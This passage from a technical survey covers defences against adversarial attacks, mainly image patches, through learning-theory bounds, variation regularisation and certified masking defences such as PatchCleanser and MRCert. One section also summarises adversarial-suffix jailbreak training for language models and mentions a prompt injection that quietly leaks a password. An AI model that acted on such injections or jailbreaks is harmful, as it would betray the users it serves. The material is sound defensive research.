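| VGG-19, CIFAR | 87.7 | 39.7 | 26.4 |
| VGG-19 with truncation, CIFAR | 87.3 | 67.8 | 53.1 |

Adversarial training alone gave the fully connected network no protection, even though the attacks could appear anywhere in the image. As in the three-feature example, covering every location wasn't enough without a suitable model.

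These attacks could set pixels far outside the normal range, which explains part of the difference. In another test, the median number of pixels needed to fool the ordinary MNIST network was 1 when values could reach 100 times the normal range, but 13 when they had to stay within it. For the truncated network, the medians were 17 and 21. Truncation's advantage is therefore much smaller for pixel values that a camera could produce. The search gap also matters, since the truncated MNIST network's 85.9% accuracy with 8 changed pixels was measured against an attacker limited to 300 queries.

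#### A guarantee for the trained classifier

A classifier trained on a limited number of examples might still do much worse on new ones. Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani (2024), in *Generalization Properties of Adversarial Training for ℓ0-Bounded Adversarial Attacks*, proved a limit on this loss for truncated linear classifiers. With probability at least 1 − δ,

robust error after training ≤ lowest possible robust error + c √( d log( (en/d) [C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2)] ) / n ) + 5 √( 2 log(8/δ) / n )

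Here n is the number of training examples, e is about 2.718, c is a fixed constant, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a set of a items. The "lowest possible" error is the lowest that any truncated linear classifier can reach. The bound holds for any distribution of the data, and the two added terms shrink towards zero as n grows.

Standard proofs don't work here because truncation isn't linear. In their example with k = 1, the inputs (10, 9, −100) and (−100, 1, 2) have middle values of 9 and 1, but the middle value of their sum is −90, not 10. They solved this by showing that the signs of C(d, 2k) + C(d, 2) ordinary weighted sums determine the sign of the truncated sum.

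The term C(d, 2k) reflects the number of possible locations. For MNIST's 784 pixels and k = 10, it is about 10^39, but only its logarithm, about 91, enters the bound. With MNIST's 60,000 training images, the first square root is still about 1.1 before multiplication by c. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound gives no information unless c is small. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take about eight million images.

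The theorem also assumes that training uses a perfect attack over all possible sets of k features and finds the weights with the lowest training error. It therefore doesn't cover a defender who simulates attacks at only some locations.

### Learning by asking an attacker

Delgosha and colleagues assume that the defender knows which attacks are possible. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, ask what a defender can achieve without a description of the perturbation set. They consider three ways the defender could learn about this set.

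- **A perfect attack oracle.** The defender submits a classifier and a labelled example. The oracle either returns an allowed alteration that the classifier gets wrong or confirms that none exists.
- **An imperfect oracle.** The defender can run a particular attack algorithm, which may miss alterations that would work.
- **An online attacker.** The defender deploys the classifier, sees each successful attack along with the correct label, and updates the classifier.

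#### Two measures of a model class

The guarantees depend on how flexible the defender's class of classifiers is. Two dimensions measure this flexibility. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes an opponent can force on the best possible learner in a repeated game. In each round, the opponent presents an input, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent reveals a label. The revealed labels must always agree with at least one classifier in the class.

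Classifiers that compare one number with a cut-off show the difference. Suppose each returns +1 for numbers up to its cut-off and −1 above it. The class can give a single number either label, but it can't label a smaller number −1 and a larger one +1, so its VC dimension is 1. With 1,024 possible cut-offs, the opponent can repeatedly ask about the middle of the remaining range and call the learner's answer wrong. Each question halves the number of remaining cut-offs, so the Littlestone dimension is 10. If the cut-off can be any real number, the halving can continue forever and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

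#### The CycleRobust algorithm

The simplest method for a perfect oracle is CycleRobust. It uses an online learner, which is any procedure that updates its classifier after each mistake.

1. Start with the learner's initial classifier and an empty list.
2. Ask the oracle about the current classifier on each training example in turn.
3. If the oracle returns a successful alteration, add it to the list with the correct label and update the classifier.
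4. Repeat until the classifier gets through the whole training set without a successful attack.

In the three-feature example, the learner might try four classifiers in order: reading feature 1, reading feature 2, reading feature 3, and the majority vote. With an oracle for attacks on any feature, the first three fail and CycleRobust ends with the majority vote. With an oracle for attacks on feature 1 alone, it stops at the classifier that reads feature 2. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, but whether the result is safe depends on which attacks the oracle covers.

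CycleRobust always stops if some classifier in the class resists every allowed attack. Each successful alteration is a mistake by the online learner, and the best learner makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Every pass except the last includes at least one mistake, so CycleRobust makes at most L + 1 passes.

Montasser and colleagues proved that to reach a robust error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, CycleRobust needs

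- a number of training examples m proportional to (L + log(1/δ)) / ε, and
- about m × L oracle calls.

The final classifier does well on new examples because it depends only on the few training examples whose alterations are on the list, yet resists attacks on all the others. This would be unlikely if it failed often on new data.

A more complicated algorithm runs CycleRobust on many small subsets and takes a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. The number of training examples it needs depends on the VC dimension and a related quantity, the dual VC dimension, instead of L. This can greatly reduce the number of examples, but the number of oracle calls grows exponentially with the product of the two dimensions' squares, which is 625 if both dimensions are 5.

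Voting can also produce a classifier that isn't in the original class. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, shows that a learner sometimes has to output such a classifier to be robust. In the three-feature example, each classifier that reads one feature is linear, but their majority vote isn't.

If no classifier in the class resists every attack, the guarantees are weaker. One of the algorithms then has a robust error of at most twice the lowest possible, plus ε.

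#### Why more clean data isn't enough

Montasser and colleagues also proved that some oracle calls are unavoidable. For any class, there is a data distribution on which every learner may need a number of calls that grows at least as fast as log log L. This holds even if the learner knows the distribution of clean data exactly. For the class of cut-offs, the number grows in proportion to L.

In the proof, the attacker's perturbation set is one of many possible sets, and no amount of clean data shows which one. The learner has to find out from the oracle's answers. With 1,025 possible cut-offs, the proof gives a minimum of five oracle calls.

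*Adversarially Robust Learning with Uncertain Perturbation Sets* (Lechner, Pathak and Urner, 2023) studies a defender who knows something about the possible attacks, such as a list of candidate perturbation sets. It shows that a defender with a perfect oracle can learn some classes with infinite Littlestone dimension, for which the earlier results gave no guarantee. It also identifies classes that a defender can learn without any oracle calls or knowledge of the perturbation set, but only if the classifier may decline to answer.

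### From one location to a list of locations

Montasser and colleagues point out that a defender who wants protection against several kinds of attack can build a perfect oracle for each and combine them into one. The combined oracle calls each separate oracle in turn and returns the first successful alteration. It confirms that the classifier is robust only if every separate oracle does.

The same construction works for locations. Rao and colleagues' patch had 336 allowed placements, so a combined oracle would make up to 336 calls per question. A language-model developer could build one oracle for each position where an injection might appear. Computation grows in proportion to the number of locations. CycleRobust's bounds on training examples and successful alterations stay the same, because the Littlestone dimension depends only on the class of classifiers.

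This is encouraging for defenders who can list every location, and it supports varying the location during training. But the guarantee doesn't cover locations missing from the list. A longer list also makes it less likely that any one classifier resists every attack. Tramèr and Boneh proved that resisting one type of perturbation can conflict with resisting another.

Building a perfect oracle for even one location is harder. With 256 settings for each colour value, there are about 10^462 possible 8 × 8 patches.

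### Imperfect and online attackers

With an imperfect oracle, Montasser and colleagues could guarantee robustness only to the attack algorithm used in training. Their method runs the attack on new examples, updates the classifier after each successful attack, and returns a classifier once it has survived enough attacks in a row. A long run of survival is good evidence of a low failure rate, because a classifier that fails against 5% of attacks has only a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of surviving 100 independent ones.

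It is evidence only about that attack, so the search gap remains. The guarantee also requires a fixed attack algorithm, so it doesn't cover adaptive attacks.

In the online setting, the number of successful attacks is at most the Littlestone dimension, no matter which methods the attacker uses or how often they change. This limit assumes that some classifier in the class resists every attack, and that the defender finds out about every successful attack and the input's correct label. The defender might discover a misread traffic sign after an accident, but might never discover a prompt injection that quietly sends a password to an attacker, in which case the model can't learn from it.

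### A bound based on how much the features vary

In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) asked which properties of a trained model help it resist attacks that training left out. They compared a source threat model S, used in training, with a larger target threat model T that contains S. For a patch that moves, T would include both the training locations and the new ones.

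They split the difference between the loss on new data under T and the training loss under S into two parts:

(loss under T − loss under S) + (loss under S − training loss under S)

The first part is the extra loss from unforeseen attacks, which covers both the location gap and the type gap. The second is the usual gap between familiar and new examples.

To bound the first part, they divided the classifier into a feature extractor h, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and a final step g, which turns those numbers into an output. They defined variation as

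V(h, T) = average over inputs of the largest ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖

where x′ and x″ are any two alterations of the same input that T allows. They then proved that

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The output of g changes by at most σ per unit of change in the features, and the loss changes by at most ρ per unit of change in that output. The worst alteration in S and the worst in T both belong to T, so their features differ by at most the largest difference that V measures. Multiplying that difference by σ and ρ bounds the difference in loss.

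#### When variation in training is informative

The defender doesn't know T and can measure variation only under S, so the bound is useful only if low variation under S implies low variation under T. Dai and colleagues call a function that links the two variations an expansion function. They proved that one exists for certain linear feature extractors when S is a norm-bounded attack and T includes both S and a second norm-bounded attack.

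The three-feature example shows how this can fail when the attack moves to another feature. Let S be attacks on feature 1, let T be attacks on any one feature, and let h return feature 2. The variation under S is zero because h ignores feature 1. Under T, the attacker can set h's output to any value between −3 and 3, so the variation is 6. No expansion function exists for a class that includes this h, and reducing the variation under S can't help because it is already zero.

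The linear theorem avoids this by requiring that the extractor's strongest response to a change be at most B times its weakest, which excludes any extractor that ignores a feature. Under this condition, the variation in the example could grow by at most a factor of B when the attack moves to another feature. Ordinary training doesn't enforce such a condition, and a traffic-sign network that learns to ignore one corner of the image violates it.

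#### Variation regularisation

The bound suggests adding a penalty for variation to the training loss:

loss on the worst alteration in S + λ × largest ‖h(x′) − h(x″)‖ for x′ and x″ in S

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training estimates the penalty by taking gradient steps on two altered copies of an image at once to move their features as far apart as possible. Dai and colleagues used the network's final scores as the features in most of their experiments.

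The table shows accuracy in per cent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR10. The larger perturbations have limits of 12/255 in L-infinity and 1 in L2, compared with 8/255 and 0.5 in training. The last column gives accuracy when the model must resist all the listed attacks and a recolouring attack.

| Training attack | Penalty | Clean | Training attack | Larger L-infinity | Larger L2 | Warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
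| L2 | No | 88.5 | 66.7 | 6.4 | 34.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 | Yes | 85.2 | 67.4 | 13.4 | 40.7 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L-infinity | No | 82.8 | 47.5 | 28.1 | 24.9 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity | Yes | 72.9 | 48.8 | 33.7 | 24.4 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

The penalty helped most against warping, especially after L2 training, where accuracy rose from 0.8% to 34.4%. It barely changed accuracy under the training attack, so a test limited to that attack would not have shown the benefit. After L-infinity training, it lowered clean accuracy by about 10 points. The scores in the last column are still very low, considering that a classifier that gives every CIFAR10 image the same label would score 10%.

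Dai and colleagues also added the penalty to perceptual adversarial training. With the larger of two training limits, accuracy under a strong perceptual attack rose from 9.8% to 30.8%, but accuracy against four other attacks combined rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

To look for an expansion function in practice, they measured variation in 315 versions of the network for each training attack. Variation under the larger threat models stayed below a straight line with a fairly small slope, which supports the method for norm-bounded attacks. All the attacks in these experiments could change the whole image, so the results don't show whether the penalty would help against a patch in a new place. The three-feature example suggests it wouldn't help much if every training patch were in the same corner.

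### Which assumptions fail for deep networks

Deep networks trained in the usual way break several of these assumptions at once.

The gradient attacks used in adversarial training are imperfect oracles. Montasser and colleagues noted in 2021 that ordinary adversarial training had no known formal guarantee, even against new attacks from the same algorithm used in training.

The class may also contain no network that resists every allowed attack. In that case, CycleRobust might never finish, and the limit on successful online attacks no longer applies. Even the best networks in the earlier experiments made many errors under attack, and it is unclear how many of these errors came from training and how many were unavoidable.

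The Littlestone dimension is another obstacle. It is infinite even for a single cut-off on the real line, and therefore for networks with real-valued inputs and weights. Computers store weights with limited precision, which makes the dimension finite but still very large. A ResNet-20 like the one Rao and colleagues used has about 270,000 weights, or 8.6 million bits at 32 bits each. A learner that always followed the majority of the remaining possible networks would rule out at least half of them with each mistake, so it could make up to 8.6 million mistakes. That limit far exceeds the 50,000 training images in CIFAR10, and running such a learner would be computationally infeasible.

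Gradient descent is also a poor substitute for the online learner in CycleRobust, which keeps every successful alteration on its list. Ordinary adversarial training discards an altered image after one update, so a later update can undo what the network learned from it.

The variation bound doesn't need a perfect oracle, but Dai and colleagues acknowledge that it can be quite loose and that they don't know whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general.

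### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Some recent theory does apply to deep networks, but it assumes that the attack stays the same. *S2O* (2026), which uses statistics of the network's weights to improve adversarial training, builds on a bound by Xiao and colleagues for ReLU networks. The bound compares robust error on training and test data under the same perturbation limit, so it covers only the second part of Dai and colleagues' split. It also contains the product of the squared norms of all the layers. If each of 20 layers can double the size of its input, that product is 4^20, or about a trillion.

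*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a broad treatment of deep learning theory, likewise defines robust risk over a neighbourhood fixed in advance.

A result on jailbreaks does allow the attack to change between training and testing. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies adversarial suffixes, which are strings of optimised text at the end of a harmful request. Longer suffixes make stronger attacks, but generating them for training takes a lot of time and memory, so the paper examines whether training on short suffixes is enough to defend against long ones.

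They proved their result for a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer. Its prompt contains pairs of inputs and answers from a regression problem, followed by a new input whose answer it must predict. The attacker adds M pairs just before the new input and may alter the input in each by a limited amount. After adversarial training, the bound on the model's error depends on

√M_test / M_train

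where M_train and M_test are the numbers of altered pairs in training and testing. Doubling the length of the attack raises this term by about 41%, while doubling the length used in training halves it. Training on a suffix length of around √M should therefore be enough against a suffix of length M, apart from constant factors.

Experiments on five language models fit this pattern. Training on suffixes of 20 tokens reduced the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every experiment. This is one of the few cases where a theorem about a mismatch between training and attack matches results on real language models.

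However, the result is about the suffix's length, and the suffix always stays at the end of the prompt. The simplified transformer couldn't reveal a difference in robustness between locations, because its prediction depends on a sum over all the pairs in the prompt. Moving the altered pairs to the beginning wouldn't change the prediction. Real language models use position. For example, the Llama model ignored its user's request after training on injections at the end. A theory of that failure would need a model whose predictions depend on where text appears in the prompt.

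## Certified defences that cover every patch location

The strongest guarantees from learning theory need an attack that always finds a successful patch if one exists, which isn't achievable in practice. Certified defences avoid this search by running the classifier on copies of the image with different parts hidden. Wherever the patch is, some copies don't contain it, so the classifier's output on those copies can't depend on what the attacker drew. The defence then combines the outputs so that the unaffected ones decide the result, and the proof covers every patch location and pattern.

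The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the defence gives the correct label and a certificate that no patch can change it.

### Counting votes from narrow bands

An early certified defence tracked the range of values that each neuron could take, and it certified at most 30.3% of CIFAR10 images against 5 × 5 patches. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, nearly doubled that figure with a vote:

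1. Keep a vertical band of the image 4 pixels wide and replace everything else with a special value that marks missing pixels.
2. Have a classifier guess the label from that band alone.
3. Repeat this for all 32 starting columns, with bands at the right edge continuing at the left.
4. Return the label with the most votes.

A patch 5 pixels wide can influence a vote only if it shares a column with that vote's band, which is 4 pixels wide. For example, a patch covering columns 11 to 15 touches the bands that start at columns 8 to 15. Wherever the patch lies, it touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 bands, and the other 24 votes do not change.

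At worst, the attacker moves all 8 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 16. A vote of 25 to 7 has a lead of 18, so the leading label still wins by at least 17 to 15. A vote of 24 to 8 could end in a tie. The method breaks ties in favour of the label with the lower number, so a lead of exactly 16 is enough only if the leading label has the lower number. The calculation doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the same vote also protects against a stripe 5 pixels wide that runs the full height of the image.

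Earlier smoothing defences kept a random selection of individual pixels. There are about 4 × 10^73 ways to keep 45 of the 784 pixels in a handwritten digit, so those defences had to estimate the vote from a sample, typically with 10,000 to 100,000 passes through the network. The band defence has only 32 bands, so it can count every vote, which is why it is called "de-randomised". Exact counting raised certified accuracy on CIFAR10 validation images from 50.4% to 57.4%.

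The final version certified 57.6% of test images and was 83.8% accurate without an attack. It did much worse on ImageNet, where it certified 13.9% of images against 42 × 42 patches and was 44.6% accurate without an attack. A narrow strip of a photo often doesn't show enough to choose between 1,000 classes.

### Masking the image twice

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) takes the reverse approach, hiding one region and keeping the rest of the image, which lets it use an ordinary classifier at nearly its full accuracy.

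The masks must be large enough that one of them always covers the whole patch. For an image 224 pixels wide and a square patch up to 39 pixels wide, about 3% of the area, the defence uses masks 69 pixels wide that start at columns 0, 31, 62, 93, 124 and 155. A mask covers a patch that starts at column j if the mask starts anywhere from column j − 30 to column j. That range has 31 columns and the masks start 31 columns apart, so one mask always starts within it. In general, the mask must be at least as wide as the patch plus the spacing, minus 1. With the same spacing vertically, 36 square masks cover all 34,596 possible positions of the patch.

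At least one of the 36 masked images is therefore free of the patch, and the classifier probably gets that one right. But the defence doesn't know which one it is. If 35 predictions are "cat" and one is "dog", the "dog" could be the true label or a decoy that the attacker produced. A second round of masking settles this:

1. Classify the image under each of the 36 masks. If all the predictions agree, return that label.
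2. Otherwise, take each mask whose prediction differs from the most common one and add every mask in turn on top of it. If all these predictions match the first one, return that label.
3. If no label passes step 2, return the most common label from step 1.

#### Why agreement under every pair is a proof

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including pairs that use the same mask twice. Now add a patch, and let C be a mask that covers it. Any image masked with C is identical to the clean image masked in the same way, so the classifier gets it right. A wrong label would have to come out of one of the three steps:

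- Step 1 requires all 36 predictions to agree. The prediction under C is correct, so they can only agree on the correct label.
- In step 2, a wrong label has to survive every second mask. One of those masks is C, which removes the patch and restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails.
- Step 3 returns a wrong label only if the most common prediction is wrong. The prediction under C would then be in the minority, and it would already have passed step 2, because every image masked with C is free of the patch.

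To certify a test image, the defender checks all 666 distinct combinations of one or two masks on the clean image. The check involves no patch, so its result holds for any pattern the attacker might choose.

PatchCleanser, using a vision transformer, certified 62.1% of ImageNet images against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. The best earlier defence certified 26.0%. PatchCleanser's clean accuracy was 83.9%, compared with 84.8% for the undefended network.

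The defence was slow, averaging 672 milliseconds per image. An image takes 36 passes if the first-round predictions agree and 1,296 in the worst case. Using fewer and larger masks cut the average to 79 milliseconds but lowered certified accuracy to 44.3%. Xiang and colleagues also described a variant whose worst-case number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same certified accuracy and slightly lower clean accuracy.

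PatchCleanser remained the standard point of comparison for years. In May 2025, *PatchDEMUX*, which extends double masking to images with several labels, still described PatchCleanser as the best certified defence for single-label classifiers.

### Training on the worst mask positions

PatchCleanser can certify an image only if the classifier still recognises it with two large areas blanked out. Xiang and colleagues therefore trained their classifiers on images with two squares blanked out at random positions. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) instead placed the squares at the most harmful positions.

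Trying all 666 mask combinations on every training image would take too long, so a greedy search finds the single mask that raises the loss most, then the second mask that raises it most when added to the first. This takes 71 passes. A faster version uses nine larger masks to find the worst region, then tries only the four smaller masks that cover it. It takes 26 passes and produces training images for both mask sizes.

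The table shows accuracy in per cent for a vision transformer on ImageNet, with 36 masks and a patch covering 3% of the picture.

| Mask positions in training | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.1 | 58.1 |
| Random choice from the masks used for certification | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| Worst case, greedy search | 82.0 | 62.3 |

Training on the same masks as the certification procedure made almost no difference, so the improvement comes from choosing harmful positions. Estimating those positions with Grad-CAM worked less well than searching for them. With a ResNet and nine masks, certified accuracy was 45.1% with random choice, 46.9% with Grad-CAM, 51.2% with the greedy search and 51.6% with an exhaustive search. Training on sets of 9 and 36 masks also helped when Saha and colleagues certified with 16 or 25 masks, whose sizes and positions the classifier had not seen in training.

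This is adversarial training over locations with a blank square in place of the attacker's pattern, and it agrees with Rao and colleagues' finding that searching for locations during training helps. At test time, however, certification checks every pair of masks, so there is no search gap. A poor search during training can lower the number of certified images, but it can't make a certificate false.

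### A single round with more masks

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tries to remove the second round of masking. Its masks overlap so much that each possible patch position is covered by at least six of them. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the defence returns that label, on the assumption that it came from the six masks that removed the patch. Otherwise it returns the most common label.

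For a 2% patch on ImageNet, the paper reports 84.5% clean accuracy and 75.5% certified accuracy, the latter 13.4 points higher than PatchCleanser's. But its theorems prove only that enough masks cover the patch, not that the voting rule finds the right label. The rule could fail if a seventh mask covers all but a sliver of the patch and the classifier gets that image right too. The correct label would then appear seven times instead of six, and the defence would return the most common label, which the attacker may control. The attacker could also make a wrong label appear exactly six times.

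The results for a 3% patch support this too, because the reported certified accuracy is higher when only one mask has to cover the patch (78.6%) than when six do (74.0%). With one mask, the label must be resolved from a lone "dog" among many "cats", which is the problem that made PatchCleanser's second round necessary. The 75.5% probably measures how often the classifier is correct when a single mask is applied, so unlike PatchCleanser's 62.1%, it shouldn't count as a proven minimum.

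The saving in computation is also doubtful. The computation in Lyu and colleagues' method grows in proportion to the number of masks, but the method uses many more masks than PatchCleanser. By their formula, the 2% setting needs 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, and the model has to classify every image with each mask applied. PatchCleanser needs 36 passes for an image if the first-round predictions agree.

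### Certifying an image that may already contain a patch

PatchCleanser's certificates are for clean test images with known labels. They can be used to estimate how often the defence will hold, but not to decide whether to trust the label on a particular photo that may already contain a patch.

*MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proved that when an attack on a certified image succeeds, the unmasked prediction never stays the same under every pair of masks. The mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, which differs from the unmasked prediction. A rule that trusts a label only if the prediction stays the same would therefore reject exactly the images that the defence has repaired.

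Their own defence uses up to four masks at once:

1. If the prediction stays the same under every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose prediction stays the same when any two more masks are added, and return that prediction.
3. Otherwise, look for two masks whose joint prediction survives any two more, and return that.
4. If nothing passes, return the original prediction.

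A label from step 1 receives a certificate if it also stays the same under every combination of three masks. A label from step 2 receives one if the prediction under at least one mask stays the same when any three more masks are added.

The certificate proves that the classifier would return the same label for every image that differs from the input only in one patch-sized region. A patched input differs from the original clean image only in such a region, so both get the same label. That label can still be wrong, because the classifier also makes mistakes on clean images.

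The table compares MRCert and *PatchCURE* (2023) on ImageNet. PatchCURE is a more efficient successor to PatchCleanser that can apply the masks inside the network. Figures are in per cent. The last column gives the share of images that received both the correct label and a certificate, counting only images on which a real attack had fooled the undefended classifier.

| Patch width | Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified, clean images | Certified, attacked images |
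|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.6 | 63.5 | 0 |
| 16 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 57.8 | 35.1 |
| 32 pixels | PatchCURE | 81.4 | 53.4 | 0 |
| 32 pixels | MRCert | 81.3 | 39.5 | 24.8 |

MRCert certifies fewer clean images because its condition involves more masks, and the drop is large for the wider patch. Voting defences derived from de-randomised smoothing can also certify attacked images, but the one Zhou and colleagues tested was only 71.4% accurate on clean images. Certifying ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with MRCert took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. That is fast enough for checking uploaded photos but too slow for use in a moving car.

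### What the defender must know in advance

These defences don't need to know the patch's location, but they assume a maximum size. In the example with six mask positions, a patch 40 pixels wide is one pixel over the limit. If it starts at column 30, it extends one column past the right edge of the first mask and one column past the left edge of the second, so no mask fully covers it and the proof no longer applies. PatchGuard, a certified defence from 2020, is just as sensitive to patch size. According to *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021), it gives no robustness against patches even slightly larger than the size it assumes.

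Overestimating the patch's size is much safer than underestimating it. When Xiang and colleagues assumed up to four times the patch's real area, clean accuracy hardly changed and certified accuracy fell gradually. Very large patches are still hard to defend against because the masks must be even larger. PatchCleanser certified 20.5% of images against a patch 112 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image. Adversarial clothing is even harder, because a mask that covers the whole outfit also hides most of the person.

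Certified accuracy also depends on the shape and number of patches. Six mask shapes are enough to cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the image's area, from thin strips to squares. On a sample of 500 ImageNet images, allowing all these rectangles reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two separate patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%.

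A patch certificate also offers no protection against other types of attack. Levine and Feizi tested their defended model against faint changes to the whole image, which can affect all 32 bands at once, and found it somewhat less accurate than an undefended model under the same attack.

### Certified and empirical accuracy

Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper limit on a model's true robustness, while certified accuracy is a lower limit, because an image without a certificate may still be safe. For example, an image of a dog might go uncertified because the classifier fails to recognise the dog behind two large masks, even though no patch of the permitted size could fool the defence.

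With patches 32 pixels wide, PatchCURE certified 53.4% of clean ImageNet images and correctly labelled 62.2% of a sample of attacked ones. Its true robust accuracy probably lies between these two figures. The attack targeted the underlying classifier without accounting for the masking, so an adaptive attack could well lower the second figure.

The next table compares certified defences with adversarial training on CIFAR10. Accuracy is in per cent, and the figures for adversarial training come from the strongest attack reported for each network.

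| Defence | Patch | Permitted locations | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Rao and colleagues | 8 × 8 | Outside the centre | At most 54.9 |
| Adversarial training, Zhong and Liu | 5 × 5 | Anywhere | At most 56.0 |
| De-randomised smoothing | 5 × 5 | Anywhere | At least 57.6 |
| PatchCleanser | 2.4% of the image | Anywhere | At least 89.1 |
| PatchCleanser with worst-case mask training | 2.4% of the image | Anywhere | At least 92.0 |

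A 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR10 image, so the last four rows are for patches of about the same size. When one model's lower limit is above another's upper limit, the first model is more robust on that test, and later attacks cannot change that. The 1.6-point difference between de-randomised smoothing and Zhong and Liu's network is too small to mean much, since the test images may differ. PatchCleanser's lead of more than 30 points is far too large for different test images to explain.

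The 30-point gap between masking and adversarial training can't be attributed to the methods alone, because the models and image sizes also differed. PatchCleanser used a large vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet and enlarged the images to 224 × 224 pixels, while Rao and colleagues trained a small ResNet-20 on the original 32 × 32 images. A fair comparison would require adversarially training the same transformer against the same patches. The adversarially trained network would still have the practical advantage of classifying each image in a single pass.
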